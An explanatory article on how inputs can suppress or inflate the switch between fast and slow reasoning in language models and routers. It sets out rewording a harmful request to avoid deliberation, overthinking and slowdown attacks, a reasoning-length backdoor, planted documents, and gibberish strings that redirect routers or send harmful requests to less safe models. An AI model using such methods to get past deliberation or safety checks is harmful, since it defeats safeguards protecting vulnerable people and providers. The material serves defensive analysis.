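# Adversarial inputs that suppress or exploit the switch between fast and slow AI reasoning

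## How an AI system decides whether to reason at length, and who can interfere

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a request in two ways. In the fast mode, the model starts answering immediately. In the slow mode, it first writes intermediate reasoning, which the user often cannot see. The slow mode does better on many hard problems but usually costs more, so most current systems use both modes and need a way to choose between them. The deliberation trigger is whatever decides that a request gets the slow mode, or more reasoning within it.

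An adversary can make a request that needs thought look routine, so that the system answers without reasoning. An adversary can also make the system waste computation on long reasoning that a request doesn't need. How well the trigger for long reasoning resists these attacks depends a good deal on where it is in the system, what input it uses, and who can write that input.

### Reasoning tokens and what they cost

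A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Reasoning tokens are those it generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem.

Without reasoning tokens, a model gets only one attempt, with no room for rough work or second thoughts, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. With them, it can restate the question, try an approach, check a result halfway and drop a path that fails. In the page's example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by working through three divisions with remainder. It arrives at 21, then uses that result to write its answer.

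Reasoning at length can greatly improve accuracy. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba that has both modes, on AIME24, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. The model got 63% right in the slow mode, with an average output of 11,394 tokens, and 24% in the fast mode, with an average of 4,062. But reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared methods of switching on six models. When Qwen3.5-9B always reasoned, its score rose from 53.3% to 70.0% on competition mathematics but fell from 35.9% to 21.6% on a set of programming problems. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that performance often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls, and that models tend to reason too long on simple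 problems and too little on complex ones. A trigger can therefore choose too much or too little reasoning even when nobody is attacking it, which makes an attack harder to distinguish from an ordinary mistake.

Fast-mode answers are also long for direct answers. They averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 on the same problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no slow mode. Wang and colleagues used another model to check the fast-mode answers of three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model and the test. So an attack that empties the space reserved for reasoning may leave some reasoning in the answer itself, and an experiment that counts only the reserved space could overstate the attack's effect.

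Long reasoning takes time, uses tokens and fills the context window (the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once), as Wang, Yang and colleagues note in *Path-Lock Expert* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both charge for reasoning tokens as output. In an example from a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 billed tokens. Customers pay for reasoning even when it doesn't produce a useful answer. A developer can set a hard cap on output, but according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a model that hits the cap while still reasoning returns a truncated or empty response, and Google still bills for the thinking.

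### Where the choice can sit

A user or developer can make part of the choice by setting the reasoning effort. Ning and colleagues distinguish three forms of this setting: an on/off switch, a few tiers such as low, medium and high, and a numeric budget of tokens. ChatGPT has a slider that runs from Instant to Pro, with options that depend on the user's plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

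The effort setting seldom determines whether a model reasons, though. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, and at every level, including the highest, Claude still decides for each request whether to think at all. Some recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, no longer let developers switch reasoning off, which removes the crudest way to prevent it. But Claude, at least, can still skip reasoning on a request that looks simple.

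For whatever the person leaves open, Ning and colleagues sort the existing methods by where the decision falls.

**The model chooses for itself** whether to reason at length, in the same pass in which it answers. Claude works this way, and so does Gemini by default, which according to Google adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of the request. Because one network reads the request, picks the mode and writes the answer, wording can affect the choice. Anthropic documents this as a feature. A sentence in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or at the end of a user's message makes Claude think more or less often. The effect depends on the exact phrasing, and the sentence that discourages thinking does not work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer. It can skip thinking on steps that only process the result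 of a tool, such as a web search, which is a problem because tool results can bring in text written by strangers.

**A router chooses beforehand.** The router is a separate component that reads the request and picks the model or mode that will answer it. Ning and colleagues write the chosen mode as *m* = π(*q*), where *q* is the request and π is the router's policy, so the decision depends only on the request. In their training-free version, the model itself acts as the router, running in its fast mode with at most 256 tokens to name a mode. The best-known commercial example is the ChatGPT router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it chooses based on conversation type, complexity, the need for tools and explicit intent.

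**A signal during generation causes a switch.** The model starts in the fast mode, and a function *f* monitors what it has written so far. Ning and colleagues tried two functions. One looks for any of 55 words and phrases that suggest hesitation or second thoughts, such as "wait" or "not certain". The other computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely. An attacker can influence the partial output only through the input.

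The table shows Ning and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. The accuracy figures are recalculated from the five separate scores, because the averages printed in *HRBench* are ten points lower in every row than those scores imply. Both sets of averages rank the rows in the same order.

| How the mode is chosen | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
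|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 52.4% | 5,500 |
| Always slow | 50.9% | 16,400 |
| Model chooses for itself | 57.6% | 12,400 |
| Router chooses beforehand | 54.0% | 14,300 |
| Signal during generation (entropy) | 55.8% | 21,200 |

The ranking of the three methods changes with the model, and the entropy signal gave the highest accuracy on gpt-oss-20B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Developers therefore have some reason to use each method, and they can also combine them. The blogger Simon Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.1 Auto routed each query to a model, while GPT-5.1 Instant, a model in the same family, itself determined when to think. An attacker may therefore have to bypass or manipulate two triggers in such a product.

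### Cues, and a request that matters morally

A cue is a feature of the input or of the model's own state that the trigger responds to. Two requests show why the choice of cues matters.

A router of the kind in *HRBench* is instructed to classify the difficulty of a problem. Suppose one user wants to scale a pancake recipe from four people to six. Another wants a short letter to a bank, for his mother to sign, that gives him control of her account, and he mentions that she has dementia and does not always know what she is signing. The router sends the recipe to the fast mode because it needs only one multiplication per ingredient. It sends the letter there too, because any current model can easily write half a page of standard prose. Both choices are correct by the router's standard. Anthropic and Google also describe complexity as the basis on which their models decide whether to reason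 at length.

To catch the letter, a trigger needs different cues, ones that suggest a request is morally serious. Here they would be the diagnosis, the signature of a person who may not understand what they are signing, and the money that would come under the control of the man who is asking. The trigger has to rely on such signs because working out whether a request really is serious, and what follows if so, requires the deliberation it is meant to start, and doing that for every request would save nothing.

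Signs that take little computing to detect are often easy to change. The son can leave out the word "dementia" and write instead that his mother asks several times a day what year it is and would like him to handle the paperwork. Someone who wants to waste computing can put a paragraph about a relative in danger above the pancake recipe.

An input counts as an attack on the switch only if the serious facts are still in the request, in a form that careful reasoning would detect but the trigger does not. If the son removes every trace of his mother's condition, he has deceived the system, but the switch is not at fault, because the slow mode could not recover the missing facts either.

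### Suppression and inflation

A suppression attack is an input that keeps the slow mode from starting, or cuts it short, when the request needs it. The son's reworded letter is the first kind. In the second kind, the model is already reasoning and the attacker has to make it stop too early.

An inflation attack, also called a slowdown attack or an overthinking attack, is an input that causes long reasoning the task does not need. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the results into two regimes, overthinking and unbounded drift. In overthinking, the text stays on the task and stops normally, but only after a great deal of redundant checking and elaboration. In unbounded drift, the model loses track of the task or becomes unable to stop, and typically ends up in a loop. Overthinking is harder to recognize as abnormal than a loop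 because it looks much like diligent reasoning.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) classifies overthinking and underthinking together as a special case of robustness that arises once a model can reason. But the harms are quite different. Suppressing reasoning does harm by making the answer worse, whereas inflating it can leave the answer correct, so that anyone who reads only the answers won't notice.

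### Who the attacker may be

Users control the request itself. Most have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows developers the raw reasoning, but both report how many reasoning tokens each response used, so anyone with a developer account can try a wording, see its effect and try another. Anyone can also get white-box access, which includes the internals, to models with published weights, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss. An attacker may hope that an input developed on one of these models will also work on a closed one. Zhang and colleagues find that white-box methods dominate research on ordinary language models, which makes commercial systems harder to study.

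An outsider can instead write something that the system will read on another person's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a file in a company's database. *CODE* (2026) assumes a black-box attacker who plants documents in the collection that a retrieval system searches, and the OverThink attack of Kumar and colleagues (2025) hides needless work in similar material. Such an attacker normally sees neither the victim's request nor the response, and may never learn whether the attack worked. But they can test the attack on their own account first, and a single page can affect every system that reads it.

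An attacker can also tamper with the model's training. *BadThink* (2025) describes a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour learned in training and triggered by a chosen feature of the input. This backdoor lengthens the reasoning without changing the final answer. The attacker needs access to the training process, or a tampered model that other people will adopt, but does not have to guess which cues the system responds to, having already installed one.

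In any of these positions an attacker may be adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and design the attack around it.

### Who pays

Under per-token billing, whoever holds the developer account pays. A developer who inflates the reasoning on her own requests spends her own money, so she has little reason to do it. But if a shop runs a public chatbot, it pays for requests that strangers type. Likewise, when an agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools) reads a page planted by an attacker, its operator pays for the extra reasoning. Anthropic notes that each request in a series of tool calls has its own output cap, so the cap limits the cost of each request but not of the whole task.

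Flat subscriptions partly shift the cost to the provider. OpenAI explained that, at the launch of GPT-5, ChatGPT users who reached their usage limit got a smaller model for their remaining questions. Under that kind of allowance, planted text that triggers needless work can use up the provider's computing power and part of the victim's allowance. Free accounts have no bill to deter a hostile user. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announces unlimited text chats for free users and a button that makes the model think about harder questions, and OpenAI pays for both.

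Heavy load also delays responses for other customers, and this can happen without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe how, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, a rush of users combined with reasoning that took more computing than expected saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service.

Unlike attacks that trigger extra reasoning, suppression saves tokens, so a provider watching for unusual spending would see only a slightly cheaper request. The harm falls on the person who relies on the answer, or on someone who never used the system, like the mother whose signature goes on the letter.

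## What formal analysis shows about a trigger whose cues are known

Most triggers fit a simple model. The trigger gives each request *x* a score *g*(*x*), and the system uses the slow mode if the score reaches a threshold *t*. The score may be a router's estimate of difficulty or, in a system that monitors the partial output, the entropy of the next token. When the reasoning model itself selects the mode, there is no explicit score, but the wording of the request can raise or lower the probability that it reasons at length.

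An attacker with a given purpose can usually choose among many inputs. The son who wants control of his mother's bank account can ask for his letter in hundreds of ways. In a suppression attack, he looks for one that scores below *t*. In an inflation attack, the attacker starts from a trivial request, such as the pancake recipe, and looks for a version that scores above *t*. The search takes little effort for anyone who knows the cues and how the trigger weighs them, because they can compute the score before sending anything.

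### What a threshold and a cap can do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores run from 0 to 1. The plain request for the letter scores 0.8, and the son can reword it to score 0.4. The recipe scores 0.1, and an attacker can raise that to 0.6 by padding it with a paragraph about a relative in danger. A threshold of 0.5 fails against both attackers, because the reworded letter stays in the fast mode and the padded recipe goes to the slow one. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 sends the reworded letter to the slow mode, but the padded recipe still goes there, as do more ordinary requests. Raising it above 0.6 keeps the padded recipe in the fast mode, but the reworded letter stays there too.

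A threshold can stop both attacks only if the lowest score an attacker can reach with a request that needs thought is above the highest score an attacker can reach with one that doesn't. If the two ranges of scores overlap, moving the threshold only changes which attack works. The developer then needs a different score, based on cues that attackers can't change as much.

The lowest possible threshold sends every request to the slow mode, so an attacker can no longer suppress the switch but can still try to cut the reasoning short once it has started. This setting also increases token use for all users. In Ning and colleagues' test of Qwen3.5-9B, always reasoning used about three times as many tokens as never reasoning.

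Reasoning on every request does not protect against inflation, since the attacker can still make the reasoning longer. Capping every response at *B* tokens does help, because no request can then make the system generate more than *B*. But the cap also applies to honest users with hard problems, and a cap of 8,000 tokens would cut off many of Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition problems before the answer. In principle, an attacker could also use the cap for suppression, by filling a request with so much needless work that the model runs out of tokens before it considers the serious part.

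### The game between a filter and an evader

Spam filtering involved the suppression half of this problem twenty years ago. Like the trigger, a spam filter scores its input and compares the score with a threshold, and spammers change the input while keeping its purpose. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). The filter receives a penalty for missing spam and a much larger one for blocking legitimate mail. The spammer receives a penalty for each change to a message and gains if the message gets through.

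Dalvi and colleagues studied a naive Bayes spam filter, then the usual method. It gives each word a weight according to how much more common the word is in spam than in other mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can calculate how far a message is over the threshold and look for the cheapest set of changes that brings it under. He makes those changes if they cost less than he would gain, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. Finding the cheapest set exactly is hard in general, but they found a good approximation that took about half a second per email in the slowest of their three tests and under 5 milliseconds in the others.

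The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

They then built a filter that anticipates the attack. For each email it receives, it adds up the probabilities of the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that email. This filter missed only 93 messages and blocked no legitimate mail. In another test, the spammer could not add words but could replace up to 20 with synonyms, which is closer to rewording a request. The ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the anticipating filter missed 164. Having to preserve the meaning limited the spammer somewhat, but anticipating the attack also prevented a smaller share of the misses it caused.

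The recovery depends on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, and the spammer believes that he faces the ordinary filter. He therefore makes a predictable change, which the filter can use as a cue. When Dalvi and colleagues let the players take turns in the word-adding test, the players never settled on fixed strategies. The harmless words the spammer added came to look suspicious, so he dropped them. They then looked harmless again, and he went back to using them. The filter's performance swung between two values, but in every round it did better than a filter that ignored the spammer.

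A developer who retrains a trigger on known disguises can likewise expect a real gain, but only until attackers change the disguise. The game also covers only suppression. The spammer wants the filter to miss spam and cannot alter legitimate mail, whereas an inflation attacker wants false alarms, the errors that the spam filter's designers took most care to avoid.

### How long the cues stay secret

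A developer might try to hide the cues from attackers. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied how an attacker who doesn't already know the classifier could learn enough about it to attack. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, and demonstrated them on spam data.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved a much more general result. Suppose a defender can efficiently learn a good rule of some type from examples. An attacker who observes the rule's decisions can use them as labelled examples. The defender's rule fits these examples perfectly, so the attacker can run the same learning method to approximate the rule as closely as he likes, and any improvement to the method helps him too.

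To copy a deliberation trigger this way, an attacker needs to see its decisions. Developers with an OpenAI or Anthropic account can largely infer them from the reported counts of reasoning tokens. However, the copy is guaranteed to be accurate only on average over the kind of inputs the attacker observed, and a disguised request may be unlike most of them. The attacker would still have to test disguises on the real system, but could use the copy to choose which ones to try.

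Vorobeychik and Li also considered a defender who switches at random between two classifiers. The attacker's copy then has an unavoidable error of Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree and *p* is the probability of using one of them. If they disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses each with equal probability, the unavoidable error is 5%. Two accurate classifiers seldom disagree, so switching between them gains little, while including a poor one makes the defender's own decisions worse. In experiments on Enron email, switching made the classifiers harder to copy, but the benefit faded as the defender trained them on more data and they grew more alike.

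### Random checks and repeated tries

Randomness may also help in a way that does not depend on secrecy. An attacker who knows a trigger's fixed threshold can keep inputs just below it, but if the trigger sometimes starts the slow mode at random anyway, the attacker cannot be certain of avoiding it.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out when this is the best policy. In their game, the attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour *v* that brings him a reward *R*(*v*), and he loses *c* if the defender detects him. The defender also loses something for each false alarm. In most cases no fixed pair of choices is stable, because the attacker would avoid a predictable rule and the defender would adjust the rule to catch a predictable attack. At equilibrium the defender draws a threshold at random from a particular range, and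 the attacker mostly imitates the kinds of ordinary behaviour that bring him the highest reward.

The defender sets thresholds on the attacker's reward, not on how odd the behaviour looks, so detection becomes more likely as the reward rises. For deliberation, this suggests a trigger that scores how much someone could gain from a careless answer. The bank letter would score high even though it is easy to write. But in the model, both players can tell the reward from the behaviour, and the son's rewording is meant to hide the reward.

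The model also shows that random checks deter an attacker only if he loses enough when he is detected. Suppose that one pattern is never flagged and a second is worth 3 points more to him. If he loses 10 points when detected, flagging the second pattern 30% of the time removes its advantage. If he loses only 2, he still comes out ahead by using it, even if the defender flags it every time. A person who makes a disguised request to a chatbot often risks little more than a refusal.

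The model also assumes that the attacker keeps his reward even when detected. This fits inflation, because the provider has already spent the computing power by the time it notices the long reasoning. It does not fit suppression, where a slow-mode refusal leaves the attacker with nothing, and Dritsoula and colleagues give a spam filter that blocks messages as a case outside their model. The model also allows only one type of strategic attacker, whereas a deliberation trigger faces at least two, who want it to make opposite errors. Dritsoula and colleagues warn that the game would differ significantly with two or more types.

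In an invented example, the attacker faces no penalty for a failed attempt. The model complies with 40% of harmful requests in the fast mode and 5% in the slow mode. The trigger starts the slow mode for 95% of plain harmful requests but only 10% of disguised ones. A plain request then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 6.75%, and a disguised one with probability 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 36.5%. The disguise succeeds more often only because it starts the slow mode less often, since the compliance rate within each mode is the same for both kinds of request.

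If the provider sends a random 30% of untriggered requests to the slow mode, a disguised request gets the slow mode 37% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), and its chance of success falls to about 27%. An attacker who makes ten independent tries fails every time with probability 0.7295¹⁰, or about 4%, so he succeeds at least once about 96% of the time.

| Policy | One try | Ten independent tries | Ten tries, only the random check redrawn |
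|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, trigger alone | 6.75% | 50% | 6.75% |
| Disguised request, trigger alone | 36.5% | 99% | 36.5% |
| Disguised, 30% random checks | 27% | 96% | 36.5% |
| Disguised, 90% random checks | 8% | 57% | 26% |
| Every request gets the slow mode | 5% | 40% | 5% |

The independence assumption treats the 40% and the 5% as chances that apply separately to each try. They might instead describe the mix of requests, where 40% always work in the fast mode, 5% work in either mode, and the rest never work. If the trigger also treats a given wording the same way each time, then only the random check changes between tries, and the last column applies. If the model always reasons, the attacker's success rate now stays at 5% however many tries they make. But the random checks do no better than before, because ten tries will almost certainly include one that escapes a 30% check,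 which brings the success rate back to 36.5%.

Real systems fall somewhere in between, since models vary their answers and attackers vary their wording. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than if the tries were independent, and one whose account the provider closes after the third attempt will do worse. When someone plants a disguised instruction on a web page, each system that reads the page is another try.

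The provider could make the random check once per account instead of once per request. In the independent case, 30% of attackers would then always get the slow mode and succeed within ten tries 40% of the time, while the others would succeed 99% of the time, for an average of 81%. This helps somewhat, but an attacker can try again with another account. Random checks are also expensive. At Ning and colleagues' averages, sending 30% of untriggered requests to the slow mode raises the average cost of those requests by about 60%.

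### A cost model for inflation

For inflation, the quantity to work out is how much an attacker can make the provider spend. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give the cost of a request as

*C* = *k*(*L*in + *L*reason + *L*answer),

where the three lengths are the tokens of input, reasoning and answer, and *k* is what the provider pays per token for computing, memory and energy. The attacker writes only the input, but its content also determines how long the reasoning runs. The formula probably understates the cost of very long reasoning. A model of the usual design refers back to all the earlier tokens as it generates each new one, so later tokens cost more, and a more detailed version in the paper includes the square of the generated length.

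The assumed attacker has one or more flat-fee subscriptions, each with a message quota, so the provider bears the cost. The attacker uses an attack model trained for the purpose to find prompts on open models, then sends them to the closed system.

Liu and colleagues argue that any practical attack of this kind must meet three requirements. It must have high amplification, which they define as tokens generated per token of input. It must be stealthy, meaning that both the prompt and the response resemble ordinary use. And the attacker must be able to search for better prompts without the search slowing down as it succeeds. They present all three requirements as proved, but their proofs support less than that.

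On amplification, they conclude that the best attack uses the shortest prompt that still produces output of nearly the maximum length. They argue that higher amplification costs the provider more and that shorter prompts have higher amplification. But they prove the first claim only for prompts of the same length. If the provider caps output at 8,000 tokens and the attack always reaches the cap, a 100-token prompt has an amplification of 80 and a 1,000-token prompt has an amplification of 8, yet the longer prompt costs the provider more (9,000*k* against 8,100*k*). The conclusion does hold in their more detailed cost model if output can fill the rest of the context window, because a longer prompt then leaves less room for expensive output.

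The measure comes from attacks on computer networks, where the attacker has limited bandwidth and uses a small request to one server to send a large reply to the victim. A subscriber with a message quota is limited by the number of messages rather than input tokens, so the relevant measure for him is how much each message costs to serve relative to a normal one.

The argument for stealth uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Liu and colleagues state that a detector's error must shrink exponentially as the divergence between attack traffic and ordinary traffic grows, so an attack must keep the divergence small to escape detection. That bound is wrong in general. If 99% of attack prompts were indistinguishable from ordinary ones and the other 1% were strings that no ordinary user would send, the divergence would be infinite.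 Their bound would then imply that a detector could be perfect, but it could recognize only the 1%. Their bound in the other direction is sound, and it shows that every detector does badly if the divergence is small. Imitating ordinary traffic is therefore a reliable way to escape detection but not a necessary one. The practical point still holds for attacks made entirely of gibberish, which simple filters catch.

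If an attacker searches for prompts by letting a model answer each one, the strongest prompts take the longest to test. On a server with eight processors, the time per test rose from 23 to 191 seconds as the prompts got stronger. Liu and colleagues avoid this delay by predicting the length of the reasoning from the model's internal state after it has read the prompt, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. They show that this shortcut is enough to keep the search fast, but not that an attacker needs it. The cap on output also limits how long a test can take, and at 191 seconds each, a thousand tests would take a little over two days. Some attackers may not need to search at all, since ordinary competition problems produced nearly two thirds as many tokens as the best prompts in the paper.

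So an attack can be practical without all three properties, and a defence that removes one of them will not necessarily stop it.

### How much computing a few requests can take

The cost model makes it possible to estimate what a small number of attackers can do to a shared service. Let *f* be the share of requests that are malicious, and let each cost *a* times as much as a normal one. The malicious requests then take

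*fa* / (*fa* + 1 − *f*)

of all the computing. If *a* is 16, attackers need only about 6% of requests to take half of it.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. The ordinary traffic was 100 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, and they replaced up to 10% of it with their attack prompts. The table shows the results at 10%, with the value of *a* that each share of computing implies.

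| Cap on response (tokens) | Attackers' share of computing | Implied *a* | Fall in ordinary requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 28.5% |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 49.8% |

The cap works as the threshold model predicts, and the smallest cap removes most of the attackers' leverage. Liu and colleagues object that caps this low would also cut off legitimate long answers, which is why providers often allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

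The figures in the last row are consistent only if each ordinary request took less computing than before. If attackers take 64.3% of the computing, ordinary users are left with 35.7%, and the server should handle 64.3% fewer of their requests if each takes as long as before. The number fell by only half, from 8.52 per minute at the start to 4.28 at 10% malicious traffic. That works out to 7.0 seconds per ordinary request at the start and, with 35.7% of the server's time, 5.0 seconds at 10% malicious traffic.

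The most likely reason is how the simulation mixed the traffic. Each attack prompt replaced an ordinary question, and a few of the replaced questions seem to have had very long answers. Most of the drop, from 7.0 to 5.1 seconds, had happened by the time three of the hundred questions were replaced. Under the 4,096-token cap, which would have cut such answers short, the average hardly changed, and the two percentages nearly agree. Chance differences between runs may also have contributed. Before any attack, the server was faster with the largest cap than with the second-largest, although a looser cap cannot by itself shorten an answer.

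If ordinary requests had kept taking 7.0 seconds, the attack prompts, at about 81 seconds each, would have taken 11.5 times as long. The attackers would then have used about 56% of the computing, and the number of ordinary requests served would have fallen by about the same percentage. So the headline share is somewhat too high, and the reported loss of service is somewhat too low.

Both figures come from ten attack prompts and depend heavily on what counts as normal traffic. SimpleQA questions need little reasoning, which makes *a* large. Averaged over the ten models in the paper, the attack prompts produced 16 times as many tokens as SimpleQA questions but only 4.4 times as many as SimpleBench puzzles, which people find easier than models do. With *a* at 4.4, the same 10% of requests would take about a third of the computing. The simulation also leaves out the fact that commercial servers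 process many requests at once.

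## Experiments on routers that send requests to stronger or weaker models

Routers are well suited to experiments because their decision is separate from the answer, and researchers can often read the router's score directly. Most published attacks target routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. An attacker can make the router send a query to the strong model, which wastes money and is a form of inflation, or to the weak model, which resembles a suppression attack. Sending queries to the weak model has proved harder with the methods researchers have tried.

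### How a learned router scores a query

Most of the experiments use RouteLLM, an open-source set of four routers. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) reports that RouteLLM's developers trained the routers on about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and on 120,000 synthetic examples. Each router estimates how likely the strong model is to give the better answer to a query, and sends the query to that model if the estimate reaches a threshold.

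The four routers make the estimate in different ways:

- The similarity router looks up training queries that resemble the new one and gives more weight to the votes on the closest matches.
- The matrix factorization router represents the query and each model as lists of numbers and combines them into a predicted quality score for each model.
- The BERT router is a small language model fine-tuned to predict which of the two models will win.
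- The LLM router is a larger language model, Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to predict how well the weak model would do on a scale from 1 to 5.

A developer sets the threshold to suit the expected traffic, and that threshold can almost disable the router on other kinds of traffic. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, aimed to send half of the ordinary queries to each model. When they applied a threshold based on Chatbot Arena queries to exam questions and school mathematics, the routers sent about 98% of those questions to the strong model.

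### Pushing queries up

Shafran and colleagues looked for a short string that would raise the score of any query. Their search starts with ten copies of one token. In each round it picks one of the ten positions at random, tries 32 random tokens there and keeps the version with the highest score. It runs for up to 100 rounds but stops early if 25 pass without an improvement. The search scores the string without a query attached, so the attacker has to run it only once. For the slowest router, this took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The resulting string is gibberish, and the attacker puts it in front of every query.

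The experiment used ten strings per router on 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Depending on the router and the test, the strings sent the strong model 73% to 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. In seven of the twelve combinations of router and test, the figure was at least 98%.

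For the black-box test, Shafran and colleagues developed strings on one router and used them on another without querying it first. Average success was 70%, down from 94% in the white-box test, and on the exam questions it ranged from 16% to 82% depending on the pair of routers. Strings of 50 tokens raised the average to 84%. But all four routers were trained on the same votes, so they may resemble each other more than a company's private router.

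The team tested three commercial routers in late 2024, with mixed results. On Unify, strings developed on the open routers moved 79% to 91% of weak-model queries to the strong model, and processing the 72 questions cost 1.7 times as much. On NotDiamond they moved only 15% to 21%, but that router already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the strong model. OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the questions to a cheap model. Nine of the 40 strings made it send all of them to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the cost, and the others had no effect. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the black-box approach by training several stand-in routers to imitate the hidden one, then optimizing a string against all of them. It also reports many more queries reaching the expensive model, on both open and commercial routers.

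The strings did little damage to the answers. On school mathematics, with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one, accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90% because GPT-4 answered nearly everything. When the two models were about equally good, scores hardly changed. In some cases, the model commented on the jumble of characters before answering the question. A customer who pays a fixed price per query can therefore use this attack to get better answers at the operator's expense.

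Readable text can also make a router send queries to the stronger model. Kassem and colleagues added mathematics or programming keywords to queries about other subjects, such as writing and role play, and 98% of the routing decisions changed. The same router sent all of their one-step arithmetic problems to the strong model, although the weak model could answer them equally well. The router seems to respond more to a query's topic than to its difficulty, and an attacker can change the apparent topic with a few words.

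In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o analyze high-scoring queries and write a generic opening in the same style. With this opening added, the similarity router sent 30% of simple questions to the strong model, the matrix factorization router 37% and the LLM router 69%. These rates include questions that the router would have sent there anyway. Lin and colleagues conclude that the similarity router is the most robust because it has no trained parameters to exploit, but later results contradict this.

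### Three levels of knowledge and three aims

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest comparison in *RerouteGuard*, which also proposes a detector for such attacks. They tested the four RouteLLM routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one, and set the thresholds so that each model received half of the queries in each test. They gave the attacker one of three levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker uses the router's weights to calculate which changes to the string will help most, though this works directly only on the LLM router. With access only to the router's scores, the attacker runs the search of Shafran and colleagues. With no knowledge of the router, the attacker asks a language model to write a readable opening, as Lin and colleagues did.

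The attacker has one of three aims: to raise costs by sending simple queries to a stronger model, to lower answer quality by sending hard queries to a weaker one, or to get a harmful request answered by sending it to a weaker, less safe model. The table shows the share of queries the attack moved in the intended direction. Tests of the first two aims use school mathematics problems. Tests of the third use 250 harmful prompts: 50 plain requests and four disguised versions of each.

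| Router | What the attacker knows | Higher cost (up) | Lower quality (down) | Less safe model (down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Scores | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| Similarity | Nothing | 79% | 18% | 10% |
| Matrix factorization | Scores | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| Matrix factorization | Nothing | 63% | 77% | 63% |
| BERT | Scores | 99% | 74% | 23% |
| BERT | Nothing | 90% | 39% | 14% |
| LLM | Weights | 69% | 9% | 6% |
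| LLM | Scores | 86% | 10% | 9% |
| LLM | Nothing | 41% | 30% | 36% |

An attacker who can read the router's scores succeeds 93% of the time on average when trying to get requests sent to the stronger model. The success rate is lower for getting requests sent to the weaker model, at 63% for hard problems and 42% for harmful requests.

The figures for an attacker who knows nothing about the routers are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues chose the queries that the language model would imitate by using scores from the same four routers they then attacked. A real outsider would have to use other routers.

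The readable opening sent 79% of the mathematics problems to the stronger model on the similarity router, compared with 41% on the LLM router, although Lin and colleagues had found the similarity router the most robust. This may be because its scores are close together. The median scores for the three ordinary tests all lie between 0.22 and 0.23, so a string that raised the average score by only 0.016 moved 90% of the weak-model queries across the threshold. A router's apparent robustness therefore depends on how many queries score near the threshold as well as how far an attacker can shift their scores.

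The mathematics results are also weak evidence because the routers chose between the models no better than chance even without an attack. The four routers got 33% to 38% of the problems right. Choosing the model by coin toss for each problem would have produced about 36%, since GPT-4o got 58% by itself and Mixtral got 14%.

### Why pushing down is harder

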